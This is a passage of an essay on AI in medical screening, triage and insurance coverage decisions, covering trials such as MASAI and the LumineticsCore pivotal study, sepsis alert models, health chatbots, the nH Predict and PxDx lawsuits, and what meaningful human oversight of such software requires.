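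A mammography screening trial randomly assigned 105,934 women to AI-supported screening or to ordinary double reading. According to *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*, AI-supported screening found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, 29% more than the 5.0 found by double reading. Finding more cancers is not always a benefit, because some would never have caused harm. The trial's main measure was therefore interval cancers, which doctors diagnose after a clear screening result and before the next screening is due. Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* notes that these cancers are typically more aggressive.

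*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson, 2026) reports the latest results. There were 82 interval cancers with AI support (1.55 per 1,000 women) and 93 without it (1.76 per 1,000). The researchers had decided in advance to count the new method as no worse if it led to at most 20% more interval cancers. The confidence interval ran from 35% fewer to 18% more, so the method passed narrowly. ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* presented the result as a 12% reduction, but the trial did not establish one because, as *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening* points out, the difference was not statistically significant. The evidence on sensitivity is firmer. Screening caught 80.5% of cancers with AI support and 73.8% without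 it, and specificity was 98.5% in both groups.

A radiologist read every mammogram in the trial and could recall any woman, so the software made no diagnoses. But it assigned most women one reader instead of two, without anyone approving each case. On Liu and Liu's scale, sorting the examinations is bounded delegated action (A3), while marking the images is advice (A1). The trial tested both together, so it cannot show how much of the improvement came from the marks, and a hospital that bought only the sorting could not count on the same results.

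Many Swedish regions have started using AI in screening, according to Lund University. Some evidence suggests that software could replace the remaining reader too. In another trial, ScreenTrustCAD, AI alone detected about as many cancers as two radiologists, although people still discussed the cases it flagged before recalling anyone.

### A result with no reader: LumineticsCore

Diabetes can damage the retina, the light-sensitive layer at the back of the eye. This damage, called diabetic retinopathy, is the main cause of blindness among working-age Americans. Treatment works best early, but fewer than half of people with diabetes have their eyes examined as often as recommended.

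LumineticsCore, formerly IDx-DR, lets patients take the test at the family doctor's office. A trained member of staff photographs each eye twice, and the software checks whether the pictures are good enough. It then looks for signs of the disease, such as tiny bulges in the blood vessels, bleeding and fatty deposits, and combines them into a single result in less than a minute. No doctor looks at the photographs before the patient gets the result. According to Digital Diagnostics' product page, *LumineticsCore*, the patient should see an eye specialist if the software detects more than mild retinopathy, and otherwise repeat the test in 12 months.

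*Artificial intelligence in retinal care* describes this as screening for referral, not final diagnosis. That is true of a positive result, which a specialist then checks. But a patient with a negative result may not have another eye examination for a year, so the software's answer is final until then.

*Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system* (Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues, 2018) reports a test of the device on 900 adults with diabetes and no known retinopathy, at ten primary care sites in the United States. The staff who ran it had never photographed an eye and received four hours of training. Expert photographers then took wider, stereoscopic pictures of the same eyes, and three readers at a specialist centre in Wisconsin graded these without knowing the software's output. The manufacturer paid for the trial, but an outside contractor locked the software beforehand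 and kept the company from seeing the results until the end.

Both methods gave usable results for 819 people. The software flagged 173 of the 198 who had more than mild retinopathy and cleared 556 of the 621 who did not. After statistical adjustment, its sensitivity was 87.2% and its specificity 90.7%. Both figures exceeded the trial's targets of 85% and 82.5%, but the confidence interval for sensitivity was 81.8% to 91.2%, so the true figure could be below the target. The software did better on the most urgent cases, flagging 37 of the 38 people whose photographs showed a threat to their sight.

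In April 2018, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorised the device, the first in any field of medicine to make a diagnosis without a clinician also interpreting the image. The authorisation was narrow, covering only adults aged 22 or over who have diabetes and no previous diagnosis of retinopathy. The FDA's *De Novo Summary (DEN180001)* names the one camera that clinics may use with the device, allows its sale only to physicians or on their orders, and warns patients not to rely on it to detect any other disease. Digital Diagnostics still sells the product and reports that more than 1,000 clinics have it. The FDA cleared an updated version in June 2022, as Innolitics' *K213037* (2022) records.

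### Ten thousand people

The trial's figures allow a rough estimate of how many people a device like this would miss. To have enough cases to study, the researchers recruited extra patients with poorly controlled diabetes. Among the other patients, 97 of 500, or about 19%, had more than mild retinopathy, which can reasonably be rounded to 20%. Suppose that 10,000 people take the test and all get a usable result, although about 4% in the trial did not. At a rate of 20%, 2,000 of them have more than mild retinopathy and 8,000 do not. The software correctly clears 90.7% of the 8,000 and finds 87.2% of the 2,000, missing about 256 people.

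| Result | Have the disease | Do not have it | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| See an eye specialist | 1,744 | 744 | 2,488 |
| Test again in 12 months | 256 | 7,256 | 7,512 |

The 744 people with false alarms lose time and may worry, but a specialist can correct the mistake. No human sees the 256 missed cases, which make up 3.4% of all negative results.

Doctors also miss cases. Abràmoff and colleagues cite earlier studies in which ophthalmologists who examined the eye directly found 33%, 34% and 73% of cases. At those rates, they would miss 1,340, 1,320 and 540 out of 2,000 cases. The comparison favours the software, but those studies involved different patients, and a doctor looking into an eye has a harder task than a trained grader studying good photographs. The trial could not measure how many cases such graders miss, because it used their majority verdict as the correct answer.

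Attendance probably matters more than any difference in skill. If only half of the 10,000 went to an ophthalmologist, 1,000 people with the disease would not be examined. Even at the highest of the three detection rates, the ophthalmologists would miss 270 of the other 1,000, leaving 1,270 undiagnosed.

The 256 would mostly have less advanced disease, and they would have another chance of being diagnosed a year later, though the same software may well make the same mistake on the same eye. A specialist would also notice more than retinopathy. In the trial, 11 people had a sign that can indicate glaucoma, and six of them received a negative result. The result was correct, since the device tests only for retinopathy, but a patient could easily take it to mean that her eyes were healthy.

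### ChestLink and the normal chest X-ray

ChestLink, developed by the Lithuanian company Oxipit, signs off adult chest X-rays on its own only when it classes them as normal with high confidence. A radiologist reads all the rest. It received European certification in 2022. The Swedish medical imaging company Sectra completed its purchase of Oxipit on 15 April 2026 and says it will develop the product further (Sectra, 2026). Sectra sells ChestLink in Europe and still needs approval in other markets.

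Plesner, Müller and colleagues, in *Autonomous Chest Radiograph Reporting Using AI*, evaluated the software on X-rays from 1,529 patients in Denmark. It flagged 1,090 of the 1,100 abnormal images, or 99.1%, while radiologists had caught 72.3% in their original reports, according to Diagnostic Imaging's *Autonomous AI Shows Nearly 27 Percent Higher Sensitivity than Radiology Reports*. Only one of the ten misses was critical, a faint sign of pneumonia. The software achieved this high detection rate by also flagging most of the normal images. It could have signed off only 28% of them on its own, or 7.8% of all images, according to Physician's Weekly (2023).

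In this study, the software would have signed off about 130 images, made up of about 120 normal ones (7.8% of all the images) and the ten abnormal ones it missed. Roughly 1 in 13 of the signed-off images would therefore have been abnormal, even though the software's sensitivity was 99.1%. The proportion is high because most of these patients had something wrong with their chests. It should be much lower at a clinic in Kaunas, Lithuania, which uses ChestLink for routine check-ups of employees and drivers.

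British hospitals cannot use ChestLink in this way because UK radiation rules require a human to sign every report, as Nash, Vaz and colleagues (2026) explain in *Autonomous reporting of ‘normal’ chest X-rays by artificial intelligence*. They also cite a survey in which 80% of respondents supported AI in radiology but only 5% supported its autonomous use.

### Overriding a result that nobody reads

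WHO's experts wanted clinicians to be able to override AI systems, but a clinician can only override a result they have seen and have some reason to doubt. No clinician is in that position for the 256 people in the example, so their cases get no meaningful oversight. Taking clinicians out of the process also deprives the software of the continual feedback they would provide, as *Active Learning Under Expert-Budget Constraints* observes.

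Defenders of these systems can reply that people still control the system as a whole by setting its task and limits and by auditing it. LumineticsCore supports this reply fairly well. Regulators restricted it to one disease, one group of patients and one camera. The company ran another trial when it developed a version for a handheld camera.

Choosing the limits includes a medical decision about how many misses to accept. AuntMinnie's *Can AI help rule out ‘unremarkable’ chest x-rays?* reports a later study in which Plesner's group set an AI tool to three levels of caution. At the most cautious setting, it picked out 24.5% of the unremarkable X-rays and missed 0.1% of the others. At the least cautious, it picked out 52.7% and missed 2%. Whoever chooses between these settings has real control, because they are deciding for thousands of patients at once, although they will never meet them.

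The audit is harder to get right. Hospitals normally check radiologists by comparing one reading with another, but Nash and colleagues point out that this is impossible if nobody has read the image. They also doubt that hospitals can rely on staff to report mistakes, because reporting rates for medical devices are low. They suggest that radiologists read a random sample of the X-rays the software has labelled normal.

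In the example of 10,000 people, specialists might re-examine a random 5% of those with negative results. They would expect to find about 13 of the 256 missed cases. The audit would not help the other 243 people, who would still believe they were well. If the software's sensitivity fell to 75%, the specialists would expect to find about 25 missed cases, enough of a rise to prompt an investigation. The audit would therefore help the clinic notice if the system was failing.

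Whether control of the system alone is enough depends on what patients would get otherwise. People with diabetes who never see an eye specialist would often get no examination. Most patients who have a chest X-ray in Britain will eventually get a radiologist's report, so they have more to lose. Even so, Nash and colleagues cite an estimate that 330,000 X-rays have waited more than 30 days for a report. Their proposed workflow would let the treating clinician ask a radiologist to read any X-ray the software had reported. This would restore the power to override the software whenever a clinician had a reason to use it.

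### When doctor and machine disagree

A doctor may have reason to look further when the software's result does not fit the patient. A lifelong smoker with a cough and weight loss may need a CT scan even if the software reads his chest X-ray as normal. His doctor can order one without believing that the software misread the X-ray, because the X-ray may not show what is wrong with him.

Cases are harder when a doctor and a program examine the same image and reach different conclusions. Neither is reliable enough to always be followed, and some patients would die under a rule that always favored either one. In the first Danish study, the software caught far more abnormal X-rays than the radiologists' reports did. In the later one, when the researchers set an AI tool's sensitivity to roughly match the radiologists', it missed more critical findings than they did. Its mistakes were also potentially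 more serious on average, which Plesner attributed to radiologists taking the patient's clinical situation into account.

In screening, it often makes sense to investigate if either the radiologist or the software suspects disease, because a missed case usually does more harm than an extra test, though this rule causes more false alarms. ScreenTrustCAD used a version of it. Two radiologists read each mammogram without seeing the software's result, since a reader who already knows it may simply agree. Any examination the software scored above a set risk level went to a consensus conference, even if both radiologists had passed it. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* reports that this worked better than conventional reading. People still made the final decision, and they took a second look at cases where they and the software disagreed.

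Sometimes a diagnosis has no clear right answer. *What Does It Mean for a Medical AI System to Be Right?* (Gitau, 2026) discusses multiple myeloma, a blood cancer that doctors diagnose partly by counting plasma cells in bone marrow. Experienced specialists disagree about which borderline cells to count, sometimes by enough to change the diagnosis. If developers train a program on the majority's verdict, it has no record of their disagreement. It may rate a cell as 52% likely to be a plasma cell but report only "plasma cell". Gitau wants software to state its uncertainty accurately and leave ambiguous cases to an expert. ChestLink similarly passes on every X-ray that it cannot confidently call normal.

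### Explaining a result or validating the system

A doctor who disagrees with a program will want to know why it reached its answer, and under WHO's third principle, AI should be explainable. An explanation is most useful when someone can check it. In MASAI, a mark on the mammogram showed the radiologist where to look, and she could judge whether the area was suspicious. But a mark does not show how often the software is right. As Gitau argues, knowing which part of an image a model relied on is different from knowing how far to trust its answer.

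If no clinician reads the result, validating the software matters more than explaining its output. A patient in her family doctor's office has little use for a map of the pixels that influenced her eye test result. It would help her more to know that about 1 in 29 people with a negative result have the disease, and that the test does not look for glaucoma. Those facts come from testing the system on people like her, and they would be just as useful if nobody understood how the software worked.

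Validation also has limits, because it measures average performance under particular conditions. In a laboratory study, an almost identical version of IDx-DR had a sensitivity of 97%, ten percentage points higher than in the clinics. Abràmoff and colleagues attribute the gap partly to newly trained staff taking the photographs in the clinics and partly to a stricter standard of comparison. An average can also hide poor results for one group of patients or one rare form of a disease.

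Knowing how the software works can help explain such differences. In its pivotal trial, IDx-DR gave more false alarms for people under 65. The researchers thought the likely cause was a membrane that is more reflective in younger eyes and can look like the fatty deposits of diabetic eye disease. IDx-DR has a separate detector for those deposits, so engineers can check this explanation more easily than they could in a system that goes straight from photograph to diagnosis.

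## When software ranks patients or helps refuse care

Triage software sorts patients by urgency to help decide whom staff see first, where they see them, and whether they see them at all. It is harder to control than diagnostic software because it often produces only a ranking. A doctor can check a finding such as "no abnormality" and reject it if it is wrong, but 38th place on a list is not a claim about the patient that a doctor could show to be false. And if the software never flags a patient, staff may not review her case in time to help her.

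### A brain bleed ranked 38th

Suppose one radiologist has 60 head scans to read, and each takes 10 minutes. The tenth scan to arrive is from a woman with a bleed in her brain. If the radiologist reads the scans in order of arrival, the woman waits 90 minutes. But the hospital uses a program that looks for bleeds and moves suspicious scans to the top of the list. The program misses her bleed and flags 28 scans that arrived later. Her scan is then 38th, behind those 28 and the nine unflagged scans that arrived before it, so she waits 370 minutes.

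When the radiologist opens the scan, she sees the bleed and reports it correctly, so an audit of her reports would find no mistake. The harm to the woman is a delay of four hours and forty minutes, which someone could discover only by working out when the radiologist would have read the scan without the software. The radiologist could have overridden the ranking by opening any scan at any time, but she had no reason to pick this one over the 31 others that the program had not flagged.

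Correcting a ranking, unlike correcting a diagnosis, also affects other patients. Moving the woman back to tenth place would save her 280 minutes by making 28 others wait ten minutes longer each. A doctor who moves one patient up a queue should therefore ideally know something about everyone she moves down.

As in the MASAI trial, a person reads every scan, but the sorting itself is bounded delegated action (A3 on Liu and Liu's scale).

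### Sepsis alerts on hospital wards

Hospitals also use software that alerts staff when a patient seems to be getting worse. It is often used to detect sepsis, in which the body's response to an infection damages its own organs. Early antibiotics save lives, but the first signs are easy to mistake for a milder illness.

Epic, whose electronic records many American hospitals use, supplied a sepsis model to hundreds of them before independent researchers had published much evidence about it. In *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients*, Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021) tested the model on 38,455 hospital stays at Michigan Medicine, 2,552 of which involved sepsis. At the alert threshold they used, it flagged 6,971 stays, of which 843 involved sepsis, so about seven alerts in eight were false. It gave no alert for the other 1,709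 patients with sepsis (67%), though doctors recognised many of those cases themselves. The model's contribution was to flag 183 patients whose doctors had not given antibiotics promptly.

The model was also poor at ranking patients. Given one patient with sepsis and one without, it gave the higher score to the patient with sepsis 63% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, found that most of this ability disappeared when they counted only scores from before doctors began to act on a suspicion of sepsis. The tests and drugs that doctors order go into the record, so the model may have been picking up their suspicions. That would make it least useful for the patients who need it most, those whom nobody yet suspects of having sepsis.

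Epic released a revised model in 2022 and advised hospitals to train it on their own patients' records before using it. There is better evidence for other systems. In *Prospective, multi-site study of patient outcomes*, Adams, Henry and colleagues (2022) studied a system called TREWS at five American hospitals. TREWS flagged 6,877 patients with sepsis before they had received antibiotics. Among these patients, the death rate was 3.3 percentage points lower when a clinician confirmed the alert within three hours than when nobody did, after adjustment for how ill the patients were. Boussina, Shashikumar and colleagues (2024) reported in *Impact of a deep learning sepsis prediction model on quality of care and survival* that the death rate among sepsis patients fell by 1.9 percentage points after two emergency departments in San Diego introduced a system called COMPOSER.

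Neither study assigned patients at random. Clinicians who answer an alert quickly may work on better-staffed wards, and a department that installs new software may improve in other ways at the same time. Still, these results are much more encouraging than Michigan's, and the TREWS figures suggest the benefit depends on a person responding to the alert.

Better alerts don't help patients who never trigger one. Martha's Rule, which England's NHS began introducing in 2024, is a partial remedy that doesn't rely on software. It lets patients and families who think someone is deteriorating call for an urgent review by a different clinical team. They can do this without knowing that a program scored the patient as low risk, or even that one was used.

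### Chatbots that advise whether to seek care

People often do the first triage themselves, at home, when they decide whether to call an ambulance, see a doctor or wait. If a chatbot helps them decide, no clinician can override its advice. About one in six American adults consult a chatbot about health at least once a month, according to surveys cited in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026).

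Their experiment recruited 1,298 adults in the UK. Three doctors had written ten scenarios and agreed on the right response to each, on a five-point scale from looking after oneself at home to calling an ambulance. Four other doctors listed the conditions that might explain the symptoms. The researchers randomly assigned each participant to one of three LLMs, or to a control group that could use whatever they normally would. Most of the control group searched the internet or relied on their own knowledge. Participants handled up to two scenarios each, choosing a response and naming the conditions they had considered. Each of the four groups produced 600 answers.

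The researchers also gave the full scenarios directly to the LLMs, without a participant in between.

| Model | Named a relevant condition when given the full scenario | Mentioned one in conversation with a participant | Chose the right response when given the full scenario |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| GPT-4o | 94.7% | 65.7% | 64.7% |
| Llama 3 | 99.2% | 67.0% | 48.8% |
| Command R+ | 90.8% | 73.2% | 55.5% |

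Participants did much worse than the models they were using. They named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of cases and chose the right response in fewer than 44.2%. The control group chose the right response about as often and had 1.76 times the odds of naming a relevant condition. People in every group tended to underestimate how urgent the problem was.

Information was lost in both directions between participants and the models. In 16 of 30 conversations the researchers read closely, the participant's first message left out important details, and only seven of those participants supplied more later. The models suggested an average of 2.21 possible conditions per conversation. About a third of these were correct, and participants were not good at telling which ones. Two participants described a subarachnoid haemorrhage, a bleed around the brain, in very similar words. One was correctly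 told to seek emergency care, and the other was told to lie down in a dark room.

All three models were old by the time the study appeared, and newer ones may generate better questions. But more medical knowledge alone would not solve the problem, because the models already named a relevant condition over 90% of the time when they had all the facts. Developers also could not rely on cheaper tests with simulated patients to find the problem. When Bean and colleagues replaced the participants with LLMs, the results were better than those from real people and only weakly related to them.

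A newer product also misjudged urgency. For *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*, Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues (2026) wrote 60 cases and varied their details to collect 960 answers from a health service that OpenAI had launched that January. The service recognised classic emergencies such as stroke, but rated 52% of the emergencies in the test as less urgent than the doctors did. In some cases of diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood, it advised seeing someone within a day or two. The cases were deliberately demanding and no real patients took part, so the 52% figure does not show how often users come to harm.

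### UnitedHealth and nH Predict

Insurers also sort patients by deciding which care they will pay for and for how long. Medicare Advantage plans are private plans that provide the benefits of Medicare, the US public insurance mainly for people over 65. They often require prior authorisation, meaning the insurer must agree before treatment begins. KFF, a health policy research organisation, counted nearly 53 million of these decisions for 2024. In 2026, 95% of people with these plans need authorisation for a stay in a skilled nursing facility, where patients recover after leaving hospital.

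nH Predict is a program that estimates how long a patient will need to stay in one. It belongs to naviHealth, a company that UnitedHealth Group bought in 2020. According to HEALTH CARE un-covered's *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn't New*, from a newsletter critical of insurers, it compares each patient with a database of about six million others. The lead plaintiff in a lawsuit over the program is the estate of Gene Lokken, a 91-year-old from Wisconsin who broke his leg and ankle in 2022. UnitedHealthcare paid for about 19 days of rehabilitation, and his family then paid for nearly a year of care until he died.

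The plaintiffs allege that UnitedHealth used nH Predict in place of doctors to refuse care, which the company denies. UnitedHealth Group's *Defendants' Memorandum in Opposition to Plaintiffs' Motion to Compel Discovery Responses* (2026) describes nH Predict as a tool for planning a patient's recovery and discharge. About 2,000 care coordinators, such as nurses and physical therapists, can approve coverage but cannot refuse it. They refer doubtful cases to about 122 doctors, who review each patient's records and, the company maintains, never rely on nH Predict when they refuse coverage.

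Even by this account, the program may affect who loses care. Coordinators use it to help decide when to review whether a patient still qualifies, although they make the final choice of date. If the program predicts a stay of 15 days for one patient and 30 for another, the first may well be reviewed sooner. The software could therefore influence which patients' cases reach a doctor, even if the doctor judges every case on its merits.

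The coordinators' freedom to disagree with the prediction also matters. HEALTH CARE un-covered reports that internal naviHealth documents set a 2023 target of keeping stays within 1% of the predicted length, and that staff who missed it risked discipline. On a 20-day prediction, 1% is less than five hours. If the report is accurate, a coordinator could approve a longer stay but had a strong personal reason not to.

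Skilled Nursing News' *Lawsuit Against UnitedHealth Over AI-Based Denials of Post-Acute Care Moves Ahead* (2025) reports the plaintiffs' claim that more than 90% of appealed denials were overturned. Much of the publicity about the case calls this a "90% error rate", but only about 0.2% of patients refused care appealed, according to the complaint. People with strong cases may be more likely to appeal, so we can't assume that the other denials were wrong as often.

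*Medicare Advantage Organizations Overturned Nearly All Appealed Prior Authorization Denials*, a report by the US health department's inspector general (HHS OIG), gives better figures. It examined requests for admission to skilled nursing facilities in June 2024. The 19 insurers refused 12% of the requests, patients or their providers appealed 18% of the refusals, and the insurers reversed 95% of those appealed. Out of 1,000 requests, that means 120 refusals, about 22 appeals and about 21 reversals, so the insurers reversed at least one refusal in six. Nobody appealed the other 98 or so refusals, and the data cannot show how many of those patients should have been admitted.

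NaviHealth refused 14% of the requests it handled, and insurers reversed 97% of its refusals on appeal. These figures are evidence about naviHealth's decisions but not directly about nH Predict, because UnitedHealth says its coordinators stopped using the program for prior authorisation in May 2023.

No court has yet decided whether nH Predict determined anyone's coverage. In February 2025, Judge John Tunheim ruled that federal law overrides most of the plaintiffs' claims, as The Minnesota Star Tribune's *Lawsuit alleging UnitedHealthcare used faulty AI to deny coverage advances* (2025) reports. He let two contract claims continue because UnitedHealth had promised in its policy documents that "clinical services staff" and "physicians" would make the decisions. In March 2026, the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order* (2026) required the company to hand over documents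 about how nH Predict works, whether its designers meant it to replace doctors' decisions, how the company's AI Review Board oversaw it, and how managers evaluated the coordinators. The company did not have to release the program's source code or data.

The same order cites a Senate investigation that found UnitedHealth's refusals of post-acute care more than doubled after it began using naviHealth and nH Predict in 2019. That timing supports the plaintiffs' suspicion, but the company started using a new contractor and a new program together, so the timing alone cannot show which one caused the increase.

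The court's *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order* (2026) gave the plaintiffs until 31 December 2026 to ask to represent everyone affected, with the case ready for trial around 6 December 2027. Those dates may slip, because at a hearing on 1 September the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota (2026) extended one deadline and asked both sides to propose new dates for others. A right to challenge a decision does little for a frail patient if it takes four years to use. One named plaintiff, William Hull, died in February 2026, according to *Plaintiffs' Memorandum in Support of Unopposed Motion for Substitution of Party* (2026).

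### Cigna and PxDx

Cigna's system, PxDx, is much simpler. It checks whether Cigna accepts the billed procedure for the patient's diagnosis. If not, a Cigna doctor can refuse payment on medical grounds without opening the patient's file. Becker's *Cigna physicians deny claims en masse without reading them* quotes a former Cigna doctor as saying, "We literally click and submit." ProPublica, an investigative news organisation, found in company documents that doctors refused more than 300,000 requests for payment this way over two months in 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each.

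A doctor formally approved each PxDx refusal, but this was not meaningful oversight, because nobody can detect a medical mistake in 1.2 seconds without opening the patient's file. These refusals concerned bills, so patients typically faced an unexpected debt rather than missing a test.

In its answer to the lawsuit, Cigna (2025) denied that PxDx is an "algorithm". In its *Motion to Dismiss* (2024), Cigna argued that it had not used PxDx to refuse two of the plaintiffs' claims.

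At the end of March 2025, a federal judge in California let some plaintiffs pursue claims for breach of fiduciary duty and unfair competition, given Cigna's own requirement that a doctor evaluate the need for care, according to Courthouse News' *Judge advances case over Cigna use of algorithms to deny health claims* (2025). Bloomberg Law's *Cigna Automated Claims Denial Lawsuit Gets Court's Go-Ahead* (2025) reports that the judge dismissed the claims that Cigna had wrongly denied benefits but allowed the plaintiffs to amend them. By 24 August 2026, only two named plaintiffs remained, and both sides asked for more time in the *Joint Stipulation* (2026). As with UnitedHealth, no court has ruled on whether Cigna broke the law.

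Both cases have got this far largely because the insurers promised human review, not because anyone has proved the software inaccurate. In *Plaintiffs Response to Motion to Amend* (2026), the people suing UnitedHealth argue that they paid premiums for a review process they did not receive. If that argument succeeds, a patient could have a valid complaint even if a doctor would also have refused the claim. Several US states have since passed laws on insurers' use of AI, but these cases depend on older duties.

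### A vaccine formula without machine learning

In December 2020, Stanford Medicine in California used a formula to choose which staff would get its first 5,000 doses of COVID-19 vaccine. The formula gave each person points for age, job and factors in state health guidance. Residents, who are doctors in training, were treating many of the COVID-19 patients, but only seven of more than 1,300 made the list, while some staff who worked from home did.

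Guo and Hao (2020) published the formula in *This is the Stanford vaccine algorithm that left out frontline doctors*. It consisted of rules that people had written and could read, with no machine learning. Residents scored badly because most were young and they rotate between departments, so they had no fixed workplace for the formula to count. Each rule looked reasonable by itself, since older staff face more danger from COVID-19 and some departments have more infections. But the designers had left out how much time each person spent with infected patients.

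The residents protested, and the hospital apologised and changed its plan within days. They could challenge the ranking because they worked together, compared notes and saw at once that almost none of them were on the list. Patients in a scan queue can't challenge their ranking this way. The woman with the brain bleed doesn't know who else is waiting, where she is in the queue or that software put her there.

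### The case for letting software rank

People are not especially good at triage either. Emergency nurses in the United States commonly sort patients using the five-level Emergency Severity Index. *Evaluation of the Emergency Severity Index in US Emergency Departments for the Rate of Mistriage* (Sax, Warton and colleagues, 2023) compared nurses' ratings with the care patients went on to need in about 5.3 million visits. The ratings were wrong in 32% of visits. Most errors overstated the urgency, which is safer for that patient but lengthens the wait for others. The nurses gave a high-urgency rating to only about two-thirds of the patients who turned out to be seriously ill.

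A queue with no ranking also does harm. Suppose that five more of the 60 patients waiting for the radiologist have brain bleeds, that their scans are spread evenly among those that arrived after the first ten, and that the program flags all five. They would wait an average of about 345 minutes if scans were read in order of arrival, and about 135 with the program. Their combined wait falls by roughly 1,050 minutes, while the woman the program missed waits 280 minutes longer. A hospital that cares about all six should probably use the program despite her longer wait.

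WHO demands that humans make life-and-death decisions about scarce resources and that patients can contest them. This is practical when a hospital has two intensive care beds and five patients who need them, because doctors can examine all five, discuss them and explain the choice to a family. It doesn't work for the 60 scans, where the scarce resource is the radiologist's time. She could only check the order by reading every scan, which would defeat the purpose of ranking them.

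Insurers, by contrast, already have the file and often have days to decide. If Cigna's doctors had spent five minutes on each of the 300,000 refusals, they would have needed 25,000 hours, or about 75 doctors working full-time for two months. That would be expensive but possible, and a hurried refusal does not get the patient care any sooner. An insurer could let software approve claims immediately and still have a doctor read the file before any claim is refused. The argument for fast automated triage is that delay harms patients, which gives very little support to automated refusals.

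Public opinion offers some support for caution. Durdova, Schmidt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in Prehospital Tele-Emergency Medicine*, cite research in which people accepted AI for diagnosis but rejected it for triage. Their own survey of 497 people in Germany found moderate acceptance (an average of 2.9 on a scale from 1 to 4) of AI that advises emergency doctors by video link. But the researchers told participants that the doctor would make every decision, and recruited them through websites, social media and flyers, so the sample may not represent the public.

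People cannot approve each patient's place in the radiologist's queue, but they can control the rule that sets it. For example, the radiologist could alternate between flagged scans and the oldest unflagged ones, starting with a flagged scan. The woman with the missed bleed would then be 20th and wait 190 minutes instead of 370. But the 20th flagged patient, who may also have a bleed, would become 39th and wait 380 minutes instead of 190. How to divide the risk between them depends on how often the program misses a bleed, how often it raises a false alarm, and how much extra delay the hospital is willing to impose on one patient to protect another. The two error rates are measurements, but the acceptable delay is a value judgement that clinicians and patients can make in advance, publish, and revise when they see from the records who has been waiting too long.

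## When human review is more than a formality

A Cigna doctor who refuses a payment in 1.2 seconds and a radiologist who studies a scan for ten minutes before agreeing with the software are both humans in the loop, but only the radiologist is likely to notice if the software is wrong. So a signature is poor evidence of meaningful oversight. Better evidence comes from the reviewer's working conditions, and from experiments in which researchers deliberately give reviewers wrong outputs and count how many they catch.

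### What a reviewer needs

Suppose a program prepares an order to double a patient's blood-pressure medicine, and a doctor must approve it. To catch a mistake, the doctor needs information that does not come from the program. If the program has misread the patient's kidney tests, its summary of the record will probably contain the same error and make the order look sensible. The doctor also needs to know enough about medicine to see that the dose is wrong for this patient, and enough about the program to know where it tends to fail. She needs time to open the record and the authority to change the order without being penalized. Finally, she needs a reason to look closely, which she lacks if the last 200 orders were fine and the next one looks no different.

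A review can fail because just one of these is missing. The radiologist with 60 head scans had no reason to open the one with the missed bleed. Cigna's doctors had not seen the patient's file. If the reports about naviHealth are accurate, its coordinators risked discipline by disagreeing often with the program.

Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) draw on psychology, computer science, philosophy and law to reach a similar view in *Keeping an Eye on AI*. They argue that people can intervene only if they understand when action is needed and have enough control to take it. The organisation has to choose and train these people, give them time, and make clear who is responsible for what. If it makes them responsible without giving them the power to prevent harm, human control is only an illusion.

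Gaube and colleagues consider oversight effective if it makes harm less likely or less severe. They also divide the work among several people. A radiologist might correct one patient's report, a developer might watch for a decline in accuracy across thousands of reports, and a compliance officer might order the developer to retrain the software. This division makes sense because a doctor who sees one patient at a time could hardly notice that a program's accuracy had slipped from 95% to 90%, though only the radiologist's correction comes in time to help the patient whose report is wrong.

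### Meaningful human control

Philosophers have worked on the same problem in the debate about autonomous weapons, where campaigners and governments called for "meaningful human control" before anyone had explained in detail what it required. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018), in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, offered an explanation that they also meant for other machines, such as self-driving cars. They argued that having a person in the loop is not enough, because an operator may only press a button whenever a light comes on. Even real influence over the outcome is not enough if the operator doesn't understand what the system can do.

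Their account adapts a theory of moral responsibility by the philosophers John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza. According to the theory, people control an action if the process behind it responds to reasons and is their own. A man with a severe fear of open spaces may see that he ought to help someone in the street and still be unable to leave his house. His behaviour comes from his own mind, but it doesn't respond to his reasons, so he lacks the kind of control that would make him responsible.

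Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven turn the demand for responsiveness into a *tracking* condition for machines. The system must respond to the human reasons that matter in the situation and to the facts those reasons depend on. One test is whether the output would have changed if the relevant facts had been different. They give the example of a program that learned to tell wolves from huskies in photographs. It did well only because most of the wolf pictures had snow in the background, and it would have labelled a husky in the snow as a wolf. Epic's first sepsis model may have had a similar fault, if its scores partly reflected doctors' own suspicions of sepsis.

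The *tracing* condition requires that someone can trace the outcome back to at least one person who understood the system and their own responsibility for it. A drunk driver may be unable to control the car, but he is responsible for a crash because he chose to drink. Similarly, a doctor may be unable to spot an error when she approves it, yet share responsibility because she agreed to rely on a program without finding out whether she could check its output. If the hospital gave her no chance to find out, the responsibility lies with its managers or the program's makers.

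On this account, control does not always require a person to approve every case, and such approval is not enough to ensure it. LumineticsCore arguably meets both conditions even though nobody reads the photographs, because its result depends on the state of the retina and the people who set its limits had studied how it performs. A doctor approved each PxDx refusal, but the system did not take into account whether the patient needed the procedure.

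Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's account of meaningful human control requires a system to respond to relevant human reasons, but it does not specify whose. They accept that a system could meet their standard and still serve bad goals, so an insurer's program that reliably cut costs might qualify. To protect patients, the account must also require a medical system to respond mainly to reasons about the patient's health and wishes.

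Often a program cannot respond to all of those reasons, so the hospital relies on a clinician to respond to the rest. She may know that the patient has an unusual history, or notice that the patient looks much sicker than the numbers indicate. The hospital loses that protection if she simply agrees with the program.

### Automation bias

Automation bias leads to errors of commission, in which a person follows wrong advice, and errors of omission, in which the person misses what the software did not flag. In *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of research on AI and doctors' reasoning, Sánchez (2026) traces the idea to aviation studies, whose findings researchers later extended to medicine.

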